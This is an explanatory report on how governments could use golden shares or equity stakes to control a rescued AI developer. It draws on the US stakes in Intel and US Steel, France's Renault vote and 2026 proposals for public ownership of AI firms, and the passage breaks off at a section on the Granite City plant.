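# Golden shares and government equity stakes as levers over a rescued AI developer

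## What the two instruments are and why they are proposed for AI developers

A golden share is a share in a company, usually a single one with little or no economic value, that lets its holder veto specified decisions. British documents call it a special share. A government equity stake is a block of ordinary shares, which carry the same votes and value as other shareholders' unless an agreement limits them. The US government has acquired both since 2025. In 2026, politicians and executives began to propose public stakes in AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train large AI models.

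Those proposals mostly assume a prosperous company. A developer that runs out of money and turns to the state is a harder case. The government could ask for ordinary shares, a golden share or both. It would have to settle the wording of the terms while the firm was desperate, knowing that in a few years the firm might be healthy and its managers keen to escape them.

### The terms in a worked case

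Suppose a developer with 900 million shares cannot pay its bills, and the government buys 100 million new shares from it for cash. The government now has a 10% equity stake. It receives a tenth of any dividend, casts a tenth of the votes at shareholders' meetings and gets a tenth of the price if someone buys all the shares.

If the government also agrees to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters, its stake is passive. Its 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel is an example. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that the government holds 9.9% of the company plus warrants. A warrant is a right to buy new shares later at a fixed price, sometimes only if a stated event happens. If the government in the worked case had a warrant for 50 million shares at $20 each, it would gain nothing by using it while the shares traded at $15, but would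 make about $1.5 billion if they traded at $50. Warrants are a common way to give taxpayers part of the gains from a recovery they funded.

A golden share gets its powers from the company's charter, its founding document, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles of association in Britain. The developer's charter might, for instance, create one share with no right to dividends, make the Treasury its only permitted holder and bar the company from selling its largest data centre without the Treasury's written consent. A decision that requires the golden shareholder's consent is called a reserved matter. The US government has held vetoes of this sort over US Steel since 2025.

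For an AI developer, model release and the sale of model weights are more important candidates for the list than buildings. Model release means making a model available outside the company, either through a paid service or by publishing its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

### A share of the votes against a power to refuse

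An equity stake gives the government a proportional share of the developer's value and votes, and that share can shrink. If the developer in the example later sells 250 million new shares to private investors, the government's 100 million shares fall from 10% of the total to 8%. The other shareholders can outvote the government in either case.

Another limit of an equity stake is that shareholders do not ordinarily vote on whether to release a model. They elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes, while executives decide on releases under the board's supervision. Even a very large shareholder therefore influences releases only indirectly, by electing directors who will choose executives who may share its view of the risk. A passive shareholder gives up most of even that influence.

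A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, and issuing new shares does not dilute that power, so one veto blocks a sale whether the company has 1,000 million shares or 1,250 million. The holder cannot, however, order the company to act. A Treasury with a veto over releases can hold a model back, but it cannot make the developer improve the model, hire more safety staff or lower its prices. It can get some of this by bargaining, for example by consenting to a release only if the company first runs another round of tests. But that works only when the company wants to do something that requires consent. If only releases require consent, a developer can keep its strongest model for its own staff without asking. A veto also does not prevent neglect, such as letting security around the weights decay.

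The golden share also earns the public almost nothing. A government that wants both a financial return and a say over particular decisions would need both instruments, or an equity stake with special contractual rights, which would have much the same effect.

### Why a rescue gives leverage, and why the leverage fades

A rescue is public money or guarantees for a firm that could not otherwise meet its obligations. Many people use "bailout" more loosely. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines bailouts as financial or other support that prevents the collapse of a company or an industry, and says the US has already begun one through measures such as tax credits for data centres and help with foreign sales. The narrower meaning of rescue is more useful for drafting terms because it identifies when a company has no better offer.

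When a rescue is negotiated, the existing shareholders compare the government's terms with insolvency, in which they would probably lose everything. They will therefore accept heavy dilution and a list of vetoes that they would have rejected a year earlier. Once the firm has repaid or replaced the public support and can raise private money on normal terms, they compare the government's terms with what a bank or an investment fund would offer. The government can then no longer win new concessions by threatening to withhold cash. It keeps any rights written into the rescue terms that are still in force, but the company has a strong incentive to look for ways around them.

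The Intel deal shows how strongly dependence on public money can pressure a board, although Intel was not being rescued in the narrow sense. The government's leverage came from federal grants for chipmaking. Primack describes board papers, unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, that record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that a refusal would have consequences.

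The government's leverage also depends on its alternatives. If ministers believe that the developer's failure would bring down the stock market or a vital public service, the firm's owners know that the state cannot easily refuse a rescue, so they can hold out for softer terms.

### The ownership proposals of 2026

None of the three best-known proposals of 2026 started from a failing company. On 5 June President Trump confirmed to reporters aboard Air Force One that his administration was considering public stakes in leading AI companies, and said that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The size of the stakes was unclear. According to press accounts cited by Deutscher, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, an investment vehicle would hold them, and households might receive the returns as a dividend.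 OpenAI had suggested a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper that spring.

Earlier the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had called for the government to take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), covers 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI supply chain, from developers to semiconductor manufacturers, and aims to provide an annual payment to every American, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). Asked about the senator's idea, Trump said the two of them were not that far apart on certain economic matters.

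The smallest proposed stake came from the industry. In early July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed the story on 2 July.

These are mainly plans for sharing the gains of healthy firms. Trump's stated reason was that the industry has "so much money", and Deutscher's account includes no distressed company, board seat or veto. Wu distinguishes ownership that redistributes AI's economic gains from ownership that strengthens public oversight. A donated 5% stake would redistribute gains modestly but add almost no oversight, since 5% of the votes can neither carry nor block an ordinary resolution. A 50% stake with normal voting rights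 would let the government deadlock any simple-majority vote and give it a large say in who sat on the board, but it would not give it direct power over a particular release.

The bargaining position also differs. A prosperous company that offers shares can decide how many to offer and what rights they carry. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would set both by statute. A rescue is an unusual opportunity to obtain vetoes because the firm needs cash, and neither of these other routes relies on that need.

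The federal government has meanwhile grown used to taking shares in return for public money. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to grant $2.013 billion to nine companies in quantum computing, including IBM and GlobalFoundries, in exchange for shares. By 1 December the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A future administration that had to rescue an AI developer would therefore probably find taking equity familiar, but a golden share's vetoes would take more thought.

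### The argument over bailouts

The bailout debate goes back to November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal "backstop" for the company's borrowing and withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, ruled out any federal bailout. He said there were at least five major American developers and "If one fails, others will take its place." Altman said that OpenAI would neither need nor seek a bailout, as Quartz recounted. In a letter to Altman of 28 January, the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren (2026) still asked for assurances that OpenAI would not seek an open-ended rescue, citing reports that it had committed to more than a trillion dollars of spending without yet making a profit.

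By autumn, several critics opposed a rescue on any terms. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* that Democrats should not repeat the response to the 2008 financial crisis with an AI industry that has borrowed too much. They wrote that the Obama administration had put Wall Street's stability first, held almost nobody to account and suffered politically for it. In October, House progressives urged Congress to reject federal bailouts for AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026). In November, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry "under any circumstance".

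Opponents on the right also object to public ownership as much as to public money. Kyrylenko (2026) writes in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that government stakes in AI would concentrate still more power in Washington. That objection applies more strongly to a golden share than to a passive stake, because the purpose of a golden share is to give the government control over decisions.

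Sacks and the progressives reach the same answer but picture different failures. Sacks had in mind one developer going under while its rivals carry on. The government can refuse to help in that case, and if it does help, it can largely dictate the terms. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis fear a cash shortage across a whole sector that is central to the economy. A promise never to help is hardest to keep in that kind of crisis, and a government that breaks it will have to negotiate in a hurry. This is the best reason to work out terms in advance, even for people who hope they are never used.

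### The Nvidia episode

In November 2026 critics said that the first bailout had already happened, at Nvidia, which dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lost his post that month amid a scandal that led to several congressional investigations, and his departure sent the stock market into a correction (Peck, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The board at first declined his offer to return, but it reinstated him on 23 November after Trump called for it to do so, and the company's shares opened 33% higher. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press).

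Bernie Sanders and the economist Robert Reich warned that the affair could lead to a taxpayer bailout, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026). Its headline described the intervention as "seen as" the first government bailout of the AI industry. It was not a rescue in the narrow sense, as Huamani and Madhani mention no public money, guarantee or shares for the state. Nvidia was not short of cash either. In *The NVIDIA Bailout*, Siegler (2026) called the company's finances exceptional and used "bailout" to mean the quick fix to its falling share price.

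The episode bears on the choice of instrument because a president changed a board's decision about its own chief executive, although the government had no veto over the company and no reported stake in it. Trump owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares at the time, CBS News reported, but that was a private holding and gave the state no rights. Formal rights still matter, because pressure of this kind depends on who is president, how much the company fears or needs the administration, and whether its directors are willing to resist. No later government could enforce it in court. A veto in a charter covers far fewer decisions, but its holder can still use it after relations with the company have soured.

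Talk of a formal stake followed within days. Senior White House officials told the news outlet Semafor on 1 December that Trump's remarks about a stake in Nvidia should be taken seriously, although nobody had proposed one and Trump had not raised it with the company (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"*).

No AI developer appears to have given a government shares in return for a rescue as of early December 2026. The claim that Nvidia was the industry's first bailout implies this. AI Now Institute dates the bailout earlier. Its list of measures includes direct federal investment in AI companies, but the rest are subsidies and sales help for an expanding industry rather than cash for a firm that cannot pay its debts. Evidence about how such terms hold up therefore has to come from other industries, and Intel is the most recent large case.

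## Taking an ordinary stake, as the US did in Intel

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to give the US government shares in return for grants that the company had already won. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States, and from a related defence programme. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new common shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. The government took no board seat and no other governance or information rights.

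### What each side exchanged

Of the $8.9 billion, about $5.7 billion was unpaid grants for Intel's factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme under which Intel supplies secure chips to the Defense Department. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice US companies file after major events, ties a number of shares to each sum. Intel issued 274.6 million shares when the factory money arrived five days later. It put the other 158.7 million into escrow, and the government receives one for every $20 it pays Intel under Secure Enclave. If the programme ends before all the money is paid, the government receives half of the remaining shares for nothing and the other half lapse.

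The Commerce Department, which signed for the government, dropped most of the conditions on the grants. Intel had needed to reach project milestones to receive its factory money, and it owed the department part of any project's cash flow above set thresholds. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August records the removal of both terms, along with workforce requirements that went beyond the law. Commerce also gave up its right to recover $2.2 billion it had already paid Intel, and its share of the profits tied to that money.

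A few limits stayed in force. Intel may not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, sell control of the company to certain foreign buyers, or freely expand its chipmaking in certain countries. If it breaks these rules, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

Commerce had swapped specific remedies for a general financial interest. Under the old terms, it could have withheld the next payment if Intel missed a factory milestone. As a shareholder, it has no payment to withhold, and if a missed milestone lowers the share price, it loses money along with the other shareholders. A letter to the commerce secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), called Intel "a failing company" and criticized the president for giving it billions "with no meaningful strings attached". That description leaves out the limits that survived, but the deal did remove far more conditions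 than it added.

A government that puts cash into a failing developer can take shares without giving up milestones, repayment triggers and reporting duties.

### Votes promised to the board

The government's Intel shares are common stock with ordinary votes, although some press reports call them non-voting. On most matters, the Commerce Department has promised to vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board does not recommend. It may vote as it likes on a resolution that would breach the agreement, end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, or seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement. It also need not vote in a way that breaks the law.

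The promise strengthens the sitting directors. If every share votes and the government backs the board with its 9.9%, dissident shareholders need about 55.5% of the remaining shares to reach a simple majority. In its filing, Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors. The exceptions give the government limited power, because they only free it to cast its 9.9% against a resolution, which still passes if most other shareholders want it.

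### A warrant that puts a price on a sale

Only one of the new terms is aimed at a particular business decision, and it concerns Intel's foundry business, which manufactures chips. The government holds a warrant to buy 240.5 million more shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of the foundry business, and only until 27 August 2030.

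Using it would cost other shareholders money because Intel would have to issue shares for less than they were worth. If a company has N shares trading at price P and issues M new ones at a lower price K, the loss to its existing shareholders is

N × M × (P − K) / (N + M).

Intel (2026) reported 5,043 million shares outstanding at the end of June. The share price on 2 December was $59.68 (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*). The government would pay $4.8 billion for new shares worth $14.4 billion at that price. Issuing them would reduce the value of every share by 3%, to about $57.87. Existing shares would lose $9.1 billion in total, and shareholders other than the government would bear more than $8 billion of that. This calculation assumes that the foundry sale itself leaves Intel's value unchanged and that the share price does not already reflect the warrant.

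The penalty moves with the share price. On the day the board approved the deal, Trump valued the government's shares at about $11 billion, as Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, recounts, which implies a price of roughly $25. With the June 2026 share count in every row, the formula gives these results:

| Intel's share price | Date | Loss to existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|
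| $20 or less | | none |
| About $25 | August 2025 | $1.1 billion |
| $59.68 | 2 December 2026 | $9.1 billion |
| $140.94 (record close) | 22 June 2026 | $27.8 billion |

Intel can still sell the foundry. If a buyer offered $15 billion more than the business was worth inside Intel, shareholders would gain even after the government exercised its warrant. Intel could also sell 49% without triggering the warrant, or wait until September 2030 and sell the whole business without penalty.

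The worst flaw is that the warrant stops deterring a sale when Intel is weakest. If Intel's shares fall below $20, the company may be desperate to sell its factories and the warrant would be worthless, but the national interest in Intel keeping them would be just as strong. If a rescued AI developer's terms relied on the same kind of warrant to protect its weights, the protection would be weakest during a second crisis. After a sale, the government could collect only cheap shares in a company that no longer had sole possession of its main asset.

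### The stake since August 2025

The stake has done very well as an investment, but its value has swung violently. Intel's shares reached their record close on 22 June 2026, according to Morningstar's *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026). *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) put the government's stake at about $61 billion on that day and about $24 billion on 6 November. At the 2 December share price it was worth $25.9 billion, nearly three times what the government paid. Trump told CNBC in July, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months," but this was a gain on paper, and more than half of it has since gone.

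Intel's business has recovered more steadily than its shares. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion, with sales in the data centre and AI division up 78% from a year earlier. The shares still fell 29% the day after Intel published those results and its fourth-quarter outlook. Government ownership shouldn't be credited with the shares' rise or blamed for their fall. Phillips notes that shares in the chip designers Arm and Marvell also hit records in June and have since fallen 60% and 55%.

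Intel reported a net loss of $11.0 billion for the second quarter of 2026, although its operations brought in $7.0 billion of cash. The main reason for the loss appears to be the shares held in escrow under the deal. Intel had promised to release them at $20 each, and the cost of that promise rose with the market price. The charge for the first half of the year was $13.6 billion. No cash left the company, but a developer that promises shares at a fixed price and then recovers quickly might have to explain similar losses to investors.

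The government's stake has also shrunk as a proportion of the company, from 9.9% at signing to at most about 8.6% in June 2026. The lower figure counts all 433.3 million of the government's shares, including those in escrow. Nvidia's purchase of 214.8 million new Intel shares, which closed in December 2025, accounts for part of the dilution.

Since 27 August 2026 the government has been free to sell, though only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks spreads the shares among many investors. Within weeks of the deal, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 5 September registered the shares and the warrant for possible resale, as the agreement required, though this did not mean that a sale was coming. A later administration could therefore sell the whole position, and give up whatever influence comes with it, without asking Congress or Intel's other shareholders to change any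 term.

In March 2026 Richard Paisner, a shareholder, sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department on the company's behalf to undo the deal (Paisner, 2026, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*). In April the department moved the case from Delaware's Court of Chancery to a federal court (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*). Paisner says that the acquisition was illegal and that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

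### A developer that takes $20 billion

A rescue would probably leave the state with a larger stake than it took in Intel. Suppose a failing AI developer has 800 million shares, and the state buys 200 million new ones at $100 each, for a total of $20 billion. The company is then valued at $100 billion, including the new money, and the state owns 20% of it.

The state starts with 20% of the developer, which recovers and raises private capital twice. Each time, the new shares make up a fifth of the enlarged total, and the state buys none of them. Its stake falls to 16% after the first round and 12.8% after the second.

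| Stage | All shares | State's shares | State's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rescue | 1,000 million | 200 million | 20% |
| After one share issue | 1,250 million | 200 million | 16% |
| After two share issues | 1,562.5 million | 200 million | 12.8% |

The state loses voting power in this process but doesn't necessarily lose money. If private investors pay $200 a share in the first issue and $300 in the second, the state's holding ends up worth $60 billion. To keep its 20%, the state would have had to buy a fifth of both issues for $28.75 billion, more than the rescue cost. Delaware law gives shareholders no automatic right to buy into new issues, so a government that wants that option has to write it into the charter or a contract.

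The voting power of a 12.8% stake depends on the majority required and on turnout. An ordinary resolution generally needs a simple majority of the votes cast. British companies need three-quarters of the votes cast to change their articles, and French ones need two-thirds. The table gives the turnout, including the state's own votes, below which the state could block a resolution without allies.

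| State's stake | Simple majority needed | Two-thirds needed | Three-quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 16% | 32% | 48% | 64% |
| 12.8% | 25.6% | 38.4% | 51.2% |

Immediately after the rescue, the state could block a charter change under British-style rules if less than 80% of the shares were voted. After two share issues, it could do so only if nearly half the shares were not voted. Small investors often don't vote, but the funds and technology companies that finance AI developers usually would. To pass an ordinary resolution at full turnout, the state would need the support of other shareholders with more than 37.2% of the shares, up from 30% at the start.

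Delaware law gives a minority holder slightly more influence, because mergers and charter changes there normally need a majority of all voting shares, including those that nobody votes. If the state withheld its 12.8%, a merger would need support from 57.3% of the remaining shares. The state could therefore make a close vote harder to win, but could not block the merger alone. Its position is weaker still if the founders hold shares with extra votes, as they do at many technology companies.

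### Buying a vote at Renault

A state that is short of votes can buy more shares, as France did at the carmaker Renault in 2015. A 2014 law gave double votes to shares that an investor had held in its own name for at least two years, unless two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting rejected the change. Renault's board wanted to keep one vote per share, but the state, which had owned about 15% of the company for years, wanted the double votes.

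In April 2015, shortly before the meeting, the state spent about €1.2 billion to raise its holding to 19.7%. Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, owned 15% of Renault but could not vote its shares, so the state now had about 23% of the usable votes even at full turnout. The board won roughly 60% of the votes cast, less than the two-thirds it needed, so the state got its double votes.

Nissan's managers saw the result as a step towards French state control of the alliance. Buying extra shares had won the government the vote, but by December it had agreed with the company and Nissan to cap its voting power, normally at 17.9% on most ordinary matters, to settle the quarrel. It sold the extra shares in 2017.

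The tactic also gets more expensive as a company recovers. If the example developer were worth $500 billion after its two share issues, raising the state's stake from 12.8% back to 20% would cost $36 billion at the market price. The state would also need willing sellers, who may be hard to find if the developer's shares do not trade on a stock exchange.

### Why a threatened firm may sell cheaply

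France paid the market price for its extra Renault shares. A government can sometimes pay far less, because it also regulates the company, taxes it and may be one of its customers. These powers give the government influence even without votes, as they did at Nvidia. Intel warned in its filing that the stake, combined with the government's power over laws and regulations, could discourage other companies from proposing deals with it.

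In *Equity as Tribute* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models the price of a stake when a firm sells passive shares to the government that regulates it. The government then gains when the firm's profits rise, so it adopts a gentler policy, and the owners know this when they negotiate. He solves for the price together with the firm's exposure, or how much government policy can help or hurt it.

In a hypothetical case, a firm is worth $100 billion under present policy and would be worth $110 billion under the gentler policy that followed a sale of 10% to the government. After the sale, its owners would hold 90% of $110 billion, or $99 billion, so they would accept anything above $1 billion for a stake worth $11 billion. If the gentler policy added $12 billion instead, their 90% would be worth $100.8 billion, and they would be better off giving the stake away than refusing a deal.

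Now suppose the government offers no improvement but can credibly threaten to cut the firm's value from $100 billion to $90 billion. The owners would lose as much by resisting as by giving the government a tenth of the company for nothing. Gans finds more generally that a government with bargaining power pays nothing for a stake in a sufficiently exposed firm, and that a government able to increase the exposure first will do so by just enough to push the price down to the legal minimum. So the owners' agreement is no evidence that they benefited.

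In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and Tan went to see him on 11 August. According to Stan's account of the court papers, board minutes described the deal's proposed economic terms as "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later at a price below the market price. The Commerce Department's lawyer had also urged Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

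How much the government paid for its Intel shares is debatable. If Intel would have received its grants anyway, the shares cost the government almost nothing, as Trump boasted. If Intel might have missed its milestones and lost some of the money, the government gave it something of value in return for the shares, namely immediate cash and freedom from the conditions. The lawsuit may produce more evidence. Gans's model shows only what a government could extract, so it can't settle how much this one did.

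Gans recommends allowing such purchases because, in the model, politicians care too little about losses to shareholders, and a passive stake corrects this by making the treasury bear part of those losses. The purchases would have two limits. A cap would hold the stake to the size that best corrects the politicians' bias when the firm's exposure is fixed. A price floor would make the government pay at least what each share would be worth if the government took no stake. With the figures above, 10% would cost at least $10 billion, and a threat would no longer lower the price. Lawmakers would need to know how heavily politicians weigh shareholders' interests to set the cap, but not to set the floor.

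The floor would have to be based on a valuation from before any threat, since the market price on the day after a president attacks a chief executive already reflects the attack. It would also do little in a true rescue, because shares in a developer that cannot pay its debts are worth close to nothing without public money. The state could therefore respect the floor and still take most of the company. This is harsh on the old shareholders but hardly an abuse, provided the government did not cause the crisis.

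### The case for and against a public stake

Two US policy groups, the Roosevelt Institute and Employ America, have made a case for public stakes. When a government rescues a company with a grant or a guarantee, the public bears the loss if the company fails and receives little beyond ordinary taxes if it thrives. Shares give taxpayers part of the gain, and Intel is a striking example even after its share price fell this autumn. Shares also suit a distressed company better than a loan, because it owes no interest on them and never has to repay them.

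The government may lose money on its stake. The US Treasury lost more than $10 billion on its rescue of General Motors, which began during the 2008 financial crisis, although it still judged the rescue worthwhile because it saved jobs and suppliers. A government that needs its money back by a particular date would be better off making a loan. A government stake can also hurt foreign sales. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could subject it to other countries' subsidy rules.

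For an AI developer, the more serious objection is that ownership gives the state a financial reason to be lenient. If officials delayed a model release at the example developer just after the rescue, and the delay cut the company's value by 10%, the state would lose $2 billion on its shares. Gans considers this sort of pressure partly useful because it makes politicians take shareholders' losses seriously. But the people whom a dangerous model might harm are mostly not shareholders, and a public stake gives their losses no extra weight. Rival developers would also have reason to worry, because the body that wrote their safety rules would profit when their competitor did well. Some critics also object on free-speech grounds to state ownership of companies whose products generate text.

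The state can limit political interference by promising to stay out of the company's affairs, as is often proposed. After General Motors' bankruptcy in 2009, the US Treasury owned about 61% of the new company, enough to win any ordinary vote alone, but it promised to vote only on basic matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions. That reassured private investors and kept politicians away from decisions about car models and factories. At an AI developer, the same promise would not remove the financial reason for leniency, because the state would still lose money whenever its regulators delayed a release.

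## Writing a list of vetoes, as in the US Steel golden share

A golden share with no economic value gives the state no financial reason for leniency, but its usefulness depends almost entirely on the wording of its list of vetoes. The US government took its first golden share in US Steel in June 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review comment *Tools of Statecraft* (2026). Most of the wording is public.

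Nippon Steel of Japan announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump ordered a new review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that examines foreign takeovers, and allowed the deal that June on conditions that included the golden share. The deal closed on 18 June for nearly $15 billion. The government's leverage came from its power to block the purchase, not from a rescue, and it put in no money.

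The conditions are in two documents. One is a national security agreement between the companies and the government, whose full text has not been published. The other is US Steel's charter, which the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission as the Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces Article VI, which contains the vetoes.

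### Ten reserved matters

Article VI bars US Steel from doing any of the following without written consent, whether directly or by a route such as a merger.

| Clause | What the company may not do without consent | Until |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Change or waive any part of the charter, except as the national security agreement provides | No end date |
| (b) | Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the US | No end date |
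| (c) | Reduce, waive or delay the scheduled capital investment | No end date, but the schedule runs to 2028 |
| (d) | Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| (d) | Close, idle or sell any other production location | 18 June 2035 |
| (e) | Fail to follow the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions, such as complaints against cheap imports | No end date |
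| (f) | Make a material acquisition of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers | No end date |
| (g) | Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No end date |
| (h) | Take direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from loans on commercial terms and research aid in Japan | No end date |
| (i) | Cut employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
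| (j) | Make material changes to how it sources raw materials and steel in the US, unless it intends them to benefit the company or its customers | No end date |

The price floor in clause (g) is the most precise item. S&P Global (2025) put the benchmark price of hot-rolled steel at $865 a ton on 25 June 2025. If that had been the six-month average, US Steel's own average price could not have gone below about $735. An accountant could check compliance from the invoices. But the floor restrains the company very little. Spot sales (sales at the current market price) made up 24% of its flat-rolled sales in 2024 and 44% of sales from its mini mills. S&P Global's analyst Ali Oktay said that existing contracts already limited the scope for selling so cheaply.

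Clause (j) looks much broader but is harder to enforce, because managers can say that nearly any change in sourcing is meant to benefit the company. The clause would mainly catch changes that favoured Nippon Steel at its subsidiary's expense.

Clauses (c) and (e) partly make up for the holder's inability to order the company to act. They bar the company from reducing or delaying its investment and from failing to follow a recommendation, so it has to invest and to follow the recommendation. A drafter can turn almost any duty into a reserved matter by listing the failure to perform it. However, clause (c) depends on the company receiving its permits quickly, so delays by officials could excuse a late project.

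Under Article VI, anything the company does without the required consent is void from the start and beyond its powers. This is a serious risk for anyone considering buying a plant, since a court could hold that the sale never happened. The remedy is much weaker against inaction, because a court can declare a shutdown void without getting a furnace relit or a new mill paid for.

The list omits one widely advertised veto. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) quotes the company's summary of the consent rights, which includes the "transfer of production or jobs outside of the United States". No clause in Article VI deals with this directly. Closing a plant would need consent, but moving a design team abroad while the plants stayed open apparently would not. The missing veto may be in the unpublished agreement.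 Article VI also restricts only US Steel, so it does not stop Nippon Steel from selling its US Steel shares.

The golden share also lets the government appoint one director. US Steel had seven directors in July 2025, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025), so the others can easily outvote the government's appointee. The seat is more useful as a source of information, because a director reads the board papers and can learn of a planned closure before the company asks for consent. The government lacks this advantage at Intel.

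### A perpetual share with temporary vetoes

On 14 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Trump had secured a "perpetual Golden Share", as Holland and Alper of Reuters reported. *Tools of Statecraft* and Cooley and colleagues also call it perpetual. The share has no end date, but the vetoes over plant closures and pay cuts do. Lutnick acknowledged part of this in his post, which referred to closing or idling plants before certain time frames.

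In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump described the golden share as a way to ensure that the company keeps its American plants running. Under the published charter, however, the government's power to keep them open ends in June 2027 for Granite City and in June 2035 for the rest. After June 2035, the government could no longer stop US Steel from closing its mills, though it could still stop the company from changing its name or moving its headquarters.

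In *The Nippon-U. S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans*, Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer and former national security official, argues that neither a veto over moving the headquarters within the country nor protecting salaries has any national security value. He thinks the purchase posed no security risk. Even if it did, it seems odd that the veto over the headquarters outlasts the one over the plants.

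### Who can give consent

The charter names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, consent must come in writing from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that the White House nevertheless maintained that the power was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reports that an official also said later presidents could hold the veto themselves or designate someone. The published wording doesn't mention later presidents. Heifetz points out that both departments answer to the president, so the difference may be small in practice, but a company seeking consent still needs to know who can give it.

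US Steel's charter also bars some people from acting as Trump's designee. According to S&P Global, these are three named individuals and anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned earlier in 2025 to replace US Steel's management. A rescued AI developer would similarly want to keep a rival's former executives away from its release plans.

On 20 November 2025 Trump handed the consent power to William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade. In the same letter he appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, to the government's board seat, which had existed for five months. Both men keep their roles as long as they work for the US government, unless Trump directs otherwise. Kimmitt could therefore move to an unrelated federal job and still decide whether US Steel may close a plant.

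This letter cites a Sixth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation, while press coverage from June 2025 describes the Fifth. The Sixth must have replaced the Fifth by November 2025, since Trump was using powers under it then. BamSEC, a database of securities filings, lists no charter newer than the Fifth, probably because US Steel's shares stopped trading when Nippon Steel took over. A Delaware charter remains a public record after a company's shares stop trading, so anyone relying on the dates in the table should order the current version from the state.

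Judging by Trump's letter, the Sixth probably attached the vetoes to the golden share. In the Fifth, the vetoes are in Article VI, which requires the consent of named parties without mentioning a share. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* and Techdirt both objected that this was a personal veto rather than a true golden share. Trump's letter places his designee's powers in section 7 of Article IV(B) of the Sixth, and the right to appoint a director in section 4. Article IV of an American charter commonly sets out the classes of stock, and Trump describes himself as the holder of the Class G preferred stock, the formal name of the golden share. Nothing in the letter suggests that the list of vetoes or their end dates changed.

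### Granite City, September 2025

The Granite City plant had stopped making its own iron long before the golden share existed. Recycling Today reported that its blast furnaces had been idle since late 2023 and that it was processing steel slabs from elsewhere.

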